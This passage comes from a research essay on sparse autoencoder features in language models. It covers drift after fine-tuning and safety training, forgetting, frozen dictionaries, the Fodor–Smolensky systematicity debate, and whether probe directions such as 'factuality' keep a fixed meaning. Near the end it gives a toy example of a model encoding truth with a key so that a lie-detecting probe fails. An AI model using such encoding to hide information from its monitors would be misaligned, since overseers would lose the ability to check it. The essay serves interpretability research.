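| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The small drift for tool calling may be due more to the small number of examples, 50, than to the task itself. After 400 examples, the sparse similarity in layer 22 had already fallen to 0.740 for MultiNLI, 0.762 for WildJailbreak and 0.793 for GSM8K.

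Chopra concludes that meaning drifts substantially even when raw activations look stable. But the raw and sparse cosine similarities aren't on the same scale. If an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), its raw cosine similarity is 0.99 because the vectors share a large first coordinate. An SAE that treats (10, 0, 0) as a constant and has one feature for each of the other coordinates would give a sparse similarity of 0. In a dictionary this large, a slight change in the activation can also switch off one feature and switch on a near-duplicate. Adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change to the original activations would show how much of the drop comes from this sensitivity.

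He also reports that safety training disturbs early layers more than the other tasks do, citing 30 features that switched on or off in layer 7 and only 10 in layer 22. But he got these counts by looking for unusual directions of change and listing the ten features that each direction switched most often, so they show only that he found three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The similarities in the table don't support the claim either, because layer 7 changed slightly less with WildJailbreak than with GSM8K.

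Other work finds that the change is concentrated in relatively few features. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. In layer 25, the 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change, though the other 75% was spread over the rest of the dictionary.

Setting the features that changed most to zero quickly reduced accuracy in mathematics, while doing the same to random features had little effect. Random features are a weak control because most of them rarely fire on mathematics. A better control would be features that fire just as strongly on these problems but hardly changed.

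Zhang and colleagues could also predict many of the changes without any fine-tuning. They put worked solutions from LIMO in the original model's prompt and recorded which features changed. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. So changing the context can partly reproduce the effect of training on when features fire.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, seems to cause smaller changes. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics and followed one layer through 13 checkpoints. Their SAE's reconstruction barely changed, with unexplained variance rising from 52.1% to 53.9%, but the overlap between the active features and the original ones fell from 1 to 0.716.

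The features that became stronger mostly responded to arithmetic operators and formatting, such as line breaks and the markers around formulas. Adding their directions to the original model raised its accuracy from 5% to 19% when answers had to be in the required format, about the same as the 17.5% achieved with reinforcement learning. When format didn't count, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 33%, which is within the margin of error. These features therefore mainly helped the model present answers it could already find.

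### Forgetting as a change in feature vectors

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model has already learned. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes this damage as changes to feature vectors, whose length is how strongly the model represents a feature. A vector can rotate towards others, which makes the feature harder to separate from them, or it can shrink, which the paper calls fading. Both reduce the feature's capacity, as Scherlis and colleagues defined it. The vector can also change without losing capacity while later layers continue to read the old one, in which case retraining those layers would recover the feature.

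They analyse a toy model that predicts a number from known features. Feature i has strength f_i and vector φ_i, and the output is w · Σ_i f_i φ_i, where w is the readout. When the model learns a new task, the average change in φ_i at each step is

Δφ_i = −η (Σ_j γ_j c_ij − β_i) w

Here η is the learning rate, γ_j = w · φ_j is how much the readout relies on feature j, c_ij is the average of f_i f_j, and β_i is the average product of f_i and the correct answer. If feature i never fires in the new task, c_ij and β_i are zero and its vector doesn't change. If a feature fires but doesn't help with the task, its β_i is near zero, but the sum can still change its vector. In simulations with five tasks, forgetting was worst when every feature fired in every task but only some were needed for each task.

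Masip and colleagues tested the idea on a real network by training an image classifier on five pairs of image classes in turn and following its features with a crosscoder. Fading seemed to explain more of the forgetting than rotation did. When they built a new readout from the changed vectors, accuracy recovered for the first task but hardly at all for the others. This was a small experiment on images, so it doesn't show which process dominates when a language model forgets.

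### What a frozen dictionary can't report

Most of these comparisons apply the same SAE, called a frozen dictionary, to the model before and after fine-tuning. *From Weights to Features* (2026), a study of how to train language models on successive tasks, defines drift in a typical way, as the average absolute change in a feature's strength as measured by an SAE trained on the base model. Such a measure can describe change only in terms of features the dictionary already has.

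Different changes to a feature can have the same effect on an SAE's reading, and some changes don't affect it at all. Suppose a feature has the vector (1, 0) and fires at strength 2, and the SAE measures it by reading the first coordinate. The SAE's reading falls to 1 if fine-tuning either rotates the vector by 60 degrees or halves its length. The reading stays at 2 if later layers stop using the feature.

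A frozen dictionary can also make a new feature look like drift in an old one. Suppose that during fine-tuning, the model learns a new property and represents it by adding (0.6, 0, 0.8) to its activations. In the SAE from the start of this section, feature 1's activation rises by 0.6, and the 0.8 in the third coordinate is missing from the reconstruction. In an activation with a squared length of 100, the missing part is 0.64% of the total, so reconstruction is barely worse. A researcher would conclude that feature 1 now fires in new contexts, and would give the new property feature 1's old label.

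An SAE trained on the base model can miss features that fine-tuning creates, which weakens the claim by Galichin and colleagues that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones. On the tokens where the two models differed most, the SAE's squared error was 30% to 70% as large as the squared difference between the models' activations. Some of that error would occur on any text, but some may come from features that the base dictionary lacks. The same problem affects the assumption by Zhang and colleagues, taken from earlier work, that a feature usually keeps its concept after fine-tuning.

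Du and colleagues avoid part of the problem by training their SAE on activations from the original model and all later checkpoints together. The dictionary can then learn features that appear during training, although an SAE that leaves half the variance unexplained could still miss them. They designed a synthetic test with known new features but report no results from it. Crosscoders are another option. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that earlier crosscoder work had observed concepts with no direction in the base model. As the title indicates, crosscoders can produce artifacts of their own, so some of these concepts may not be new.

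Researchers can also check a frozen dictionary's results by relabeling the features that changed most, using text that activates them in the fine-tuned model. They can then ablate these features in the fine-tuned model to see whether their effects have changed too. To look for new features, they can train several SAEs on the fine-tuned model with different seeds and find features that recur across seeds but have no counterpart in SAEs trained on the base model with the same text.

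## Arguments over whether any feature has a context-independent meaning

Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about context-independent meaning in neural networks long before researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models. In the 1980s, connectionists tried to explain thought using networks of simple connected units. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that thoughts must have parts, much as sentences have words, and that connectionism had no good account of them. The debate soon turned to whether those parts must mean the same thing in every context.

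### Coffee in a cup, a can or a tree

Smolensky argued in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) that a network's representations have constituent parts if many units together represent each thing. But he thought these parts change with context.

Smolensky's example uses a procedure that Pylyshyn had suggested in a 1984 debate. It finds a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee from the representation of a cup with coffee. Smolensky imagines that five active units remain: brown liquid with a flat top, brown liquid with curved sides and bottom, brown liquid touching porcelain, hot liquid, and a burnt smell. This pattern represents only coffee in a cup. Using a can, a tree or a man in place of the cup would leave a quite different pattern.

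We can write the subtraction as

r(X with coffee) − r(X without coffee) = c + I_X

where c is what coffee contributes everywhere and I_X is what arises only from its combination with X, such as liquid touching porcelain. If I_X were zero for every X, the subtraction would always give the same vector, as the weighted-sum picture of activations assumes. Smolensky's point is that I_X can be large. Suppose a can of ground coffee leaves three active units: brown powder, powder touching metal, and a burnt smell. It shares only one unit with the cup's five, so the cosine similarity between the two coffee vectors is 1/√15, or about 0.26.

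Smolensky compares the coffee vectors to members of a family, who resemble one another without being identical. The vectors have enough in common for the network to process them in similar ways. In a classical symbol system, by contrast, the symbol for coffee is always the same, and its context consists of the other symbols around it.

In the example, the unit for a burnt smell means the same thing for the cup as for the can, and only the larger pattern changes, so the example doesn't show that all meaning in the network depends on context. Smolensky adds that real units would stand for less familiar properties than the ones he uses. Someone who believes in fixed features could therefore accept his argument and look for them at that finer level.

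### The argument from systematic thought

The case for parts with fixed meanings starts from a fact about people's abilities:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is not a coincidence, so a theory of thought has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement.
4. Shared parts can explain the ability only if each part contributes the same content to both thoughts.

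The parts of a thought therefore have largely the same content in every context. If the part for John stood for one person in the thought that John loves Mary and another in the thought that Mary loves John, being able to think the first thought would be no reason to expect being able to think the second.

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published in 1990) present Smolensky with a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain why related mental abilities come together, it is not an adequate basis for a theory of thought. If it explains this through processes that respond to the parts of a thought, the network is at best one way of building a classical symbol system.

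In the coffee example, the dilemma is whether the different coffee vectors share anything. If they share nothing, we can't explain why someone who can think about coffee in a cup can also think about coffee in a can. If a shared component explains this, that component looks like a part with a fixed meaning, and the rest of each vector is extra detail.

Smolensky's best reply is that the vectors for coffee in different contexts only need to resemble each other. Suppose the vectors in three contexts are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). No unit is active in all three, but a later unit that adds up the coordinates and fires above 1.5 will fire for all of them. That sum is the dot product with the direction (1, 1, 1), and it equals 2 in each context, so this direction has a fixed meaning even though no single unit does. Resemblance therefore counts against neurons having fixed meanings, but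 it counts against directions having them only if later layers detect coffee differently in different contexts.

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) rejects Smolensky's later proposal to encode the tree structures of classical symbol systems in vectors. One such scheme, the tensor product, multiplies each entry of a vector for a thing by each entry of a vector for its role. If John is (1, 0), the lover's role is (1, 0) and the loved one's role is (0, 1), then John as lover is (1, 0, 0, 0) and John as loved is (0, 1, 0, 0). These two vectors are perpendicular, but the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) identifies John in either role. A researcher who compared only the two vectors would wrongly conclude that the network has no stable representation of John.

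Some critics also reject the argument's premise that thought is systematic, which *Systematicity redux* (2009) defends. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument fails but maintains that their conclusion survives the counterexamples that Smolensky and others proposed.

To apply the argument to language models, we would need to know that they are systematic too. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) describes a growing number of benchmarks for systematicity. But systematic behaviour doesn't guarantee systematic representations, since a model could learn to answer questions about both John loving the girl and the girl loving John without using the same parts for each. Even if models do share parts between such cases, the argument would support only the existence of those parts, not a fixed meaning for every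 feature in a dictionary.

### Three current positions

Today's disagreement is about directions and sparse features instead of thoughts. One view, which we can call the fixed-features view, is that a model has a definite set of features, which current methods find imperfectly. Paulo and Belrose quote Elhage and colleagues' hope to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". They also quote Chris Olah, who gives "a model will never lie" as an example of what researchers might be able to check with such a list.

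People who hold this view can explain unstable SAE features as follows:

1. SAEs can mix or miss features even in artificial data where researchers have fixed the true features.
2. The causes of these failures, such as the sparsity penalty, are also present when researchers train SAEs on language models.
3. SAE features could therefore be unstable even if the model's own features were fixed.

This is a good defence, but it isn't evidence that fixed features exist. It could also excuse any failure, so its proponents need to predict what a better method would find. For instance, if absorption causes some of the instability, a method that prevents absorption should produce more stable features. But Paulo and Belrose find that larger SAEs seem to diverge instead of converging. Proponents of fixed features could reply that a larger dictionary isn't a better method, but they should then say which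 improvements would lead to convergence.

Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and they see finding features as dividing that space into categories that researchers can divide further. They argue that if a model had one correct set of features and SAEs could find it, SAEs trained with different seeds would learn the same features. Such SAEs often learn different features, so at least one of those assumptions is false.

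Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to their loss function, which has many local optima. This explanation concerns how SAEs train, and it is compatible with a model that has one correct set of features.

One objection to the pragmatic view is that it doesn't explain why a dictionary is useful. If its features corresponded to nothing in the model, it would be surprising that they help predict the effects of interventions on new text. The best reply is that the features may correspond to something coarser than individual directions. Two dictionaries that divide the same reproducible subspace differently could support many of the same predictions.

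The choice between these views matters for Olah's example. To establish that a model will never lie, researchers would need a complete list of the features that could be involved. A dictionary that is merely useful can help find some of these features but can't show that there are no others.

On the contextual view, context partly determines what a feature means. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that "it may be misleading to use static interpretations of features or directions". Their argument is about construct validity, which is whether a measurement really measures what its name says:

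1. Researchers decide what a direction means from what it separates.
2. During a conversation, the direction for factuality can come to separate true and false answers in the opposite order.
3. Its meaning at the start is therefore not a safe guide to its meaning later.

The best reply is that the label "factuality" was wrong from the start and the direction's meaning never changed.

Lubana and colleagues also want interpretability methods to account for context, but for a different reason. They argue that SAEs assume "independence of concepts across time", although the concepts in a text are strongly correlated. They compare this with neuroscience, where some researchers abandoned the idea that the brain computes with independent neurons, each with one meaning, and began studying patterns across whole populations of neurons.

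Features can be correlated across tokens without changing their meanings. If one token is in a French passage, the next one probably is too, yet "French text" means the same thing at both. So the argument from these correlations shows that SAEs may look for features in the wrong way, but each direction could still have a fixed meaning.

### Vectors that later attention can resolve

A more direct argument for the contextual view starts from how attention works:

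1. Later layers don't have to rely on the vector at one token, because attention can bring in information from earlier tokens.
2. The model can therefore leave a vector ambiguous and resolve the ambiguity later, when it needs to.
3. The same vector could then mean different things in two texts.

Transformers use earlier tokens to predict the next one, whereas a model that could never look beyond the current token would have to predict from that token alone. This is a reply to the claim that researchers should study the vector at each token separately because a layer can read nothing else directly.

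*Compositionality*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, discusses the ambiguity of "crane" in the sentence "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam". Semanticists give the sentence two representations, one about a bird and one about a machine, and assume that knowledge of the world leads people to the right one. A language model that reads from left to right computes its vector for "crane" before it reaches "steel beam", so that vector is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention a beam or an egg. When the model reaches "beam", attention can use information from "crane", and later layers can represent the crane as a machine.

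The vector for "crane" could still mean the same thing in both sentences, though, if it stands for "a crane of either kind", which is less specific than either reading. Pointer-like features may also have a constant meaning if they always mean "the word to copy", whatever that word is.

For a more extreme case, suppose a model stores the truth of a statement in code. Let s be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let an earlier token hold a key k, which is also 1 or −1. At the statement, the model stores the product sk along a direction d. A later layer can use attention to fetch the key and multiply again:

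(sk)k = s

because k² is always 1. A probe trained on texts where k is 1 would find that d separates true from false perfectly. In texts where k is −1, the same probe would get every statement wrong, even though the model still has all the information it needs.

The argument shows that this is possible and that a vector may not contain everything needed to interpret it. But it doesn't show that trained models do anything like this. Storing s directly would be simpler, and a code must have some benefit that justifies the extra computation.

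The argument also stops applying after the last attention layer, where no more information can arrive from other tokens, so identical vectors must produce identical logits. An ambiguous vector can still be made of features with fixed meanings. In the toy model with three features in two dimensions, the hidden activation was the same when all three features were on as when none were, but each feature always had the same direction.

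### When a new label rescues stability

Even in the example with the key, "the statement's truth matches the key" is always a correct description of d. Anyone defending a fixed meaning can offer the same kind of description for a real direction whose meaning seems to have changed.

Under the role-based explanation that Lampinen and colleagues favour, their factuality direction might have meant "what this role would assert" throughout. This well-known example of an unstable feature would then be stable.

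Relabelling a feature can be a real discovery. Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron labelled "hockey" seemed to respond to Canada. Unlike the old label, the new one implied that the neuron would fire on text about Canada that didn't mention hockey.

Researchers can always find some label for a direction that fits existing results. In each conversation, a probe can score true answers above false ones or the reverse, so ten conversations can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. For each pattern, we can imagine ten roles, one per conversation, whose opinions match it. If a researcher infers what each role would assert from the probe's scores, the label "what the role would assert" will fit every pattern, and no result could count against it.

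The label is testable if someone can work out what the role would assert by reading only the conversation, without the probe's scores or the model's answers. If the label then correctly predicts the scores in new conversations where other plausible labels predict different ones, it counts as a discovery.

Some of the disagreement is only about words. One person could say that the direction always means "true according to the current role", and another that its meaning changes with the role, while both expect the same scores. Both would also agree that the direction can't serve as a simple lie detector, because a researcher would still need to know whether the role's claims are true. The disagreement is substantive when it is about whether a short rule, written down beforehand, correctly predicts the scores.

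### A test fixed in advance

Researchers could test the role label by freezing the probe and writing new conversations in which four possible labels disagree. For example, they could ask whether the Sun orbits the Earth. A plus sign in this table means that the label predicts a higher score for the true answer, and a minus sign means that it predicts a higher score for the false one:

| What happens in the conversation | Truth | What the role believes | Answer the role has to give | Claim repeated most often |
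|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model plays an ancient astronomer who argues that the Sun orbits the Earth and answers honestly | + | − | − | − |
| The same astronomer has to answer with the opposite of his opinion | + | − | + | − |
| The model plays a modern astronomer who explains that the Earth orbits the Sun, then has to answer with the opposite of her opinion | + | + | − | + |
| The modern astronomer answers honestly after quoting the ancient claim many times in order to reject it | + | + | + | − |

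The phrase "what this role would assert" is ambiguous. It could mean what the role believes or the answer the role has to give, and these readings imply different results in the second and third rows of the table. The test has to specify one, because otherwise a researcher could count either pattern as a success. "What the role believes" fits the role-based explanation better, since Lampinen and colleagues had already trained their probe to ignore opposite-day instructions.

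Before anyone computes a score, several people would read the conversations and decide what each role believes. The researchers would drop any question the readers disagreed on. If the readers disagreed on most questions, the label would be too vague to test.

The researchers could then write 20 separate conversations for each row, about different claims and with roles that the probe's training data didn't include. The label would pass if it predicted the right sign in at least 18 of the 20 conversations in every row. If the signs were random, any one row would reach 18 only about once in 5,000 attempts.

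If the label passes, the direction has a stable meaning across these kinds of conversation, and the researchers discovered that meaning when they relabelled it. If the scores match another column, the direction is stable but the role label is wrong. If the signs vary between conversations in the same row, none of the four labels is stable, which would support the contextual view. The researchers could still propose a fifth label, but they would have to test it on new conversations, and if it needed another exception after every test, it would no longer be a fixed description.

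The signs alone can't distinguish a pure role direction from a mixture of truth and belief. In the earlier example where a probe's score was T + 2S, the true answer scored 6 higher than the false one when the character believed the truth and 2 lower when it didn't. The signs of these differences match the belief column in every row. A pure role direction should give differences of about the same size in both cases, so the researchers should also decide beforehand how much the sizes may differ.

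Passing the test would not show that the model uses the direction, because the probe reads the token that already contains the answer. To show that it does, researchers would need to find a similar direction at an earlier token, steer with it, and predict for each row whether "Yes" or "No" should become more likely.
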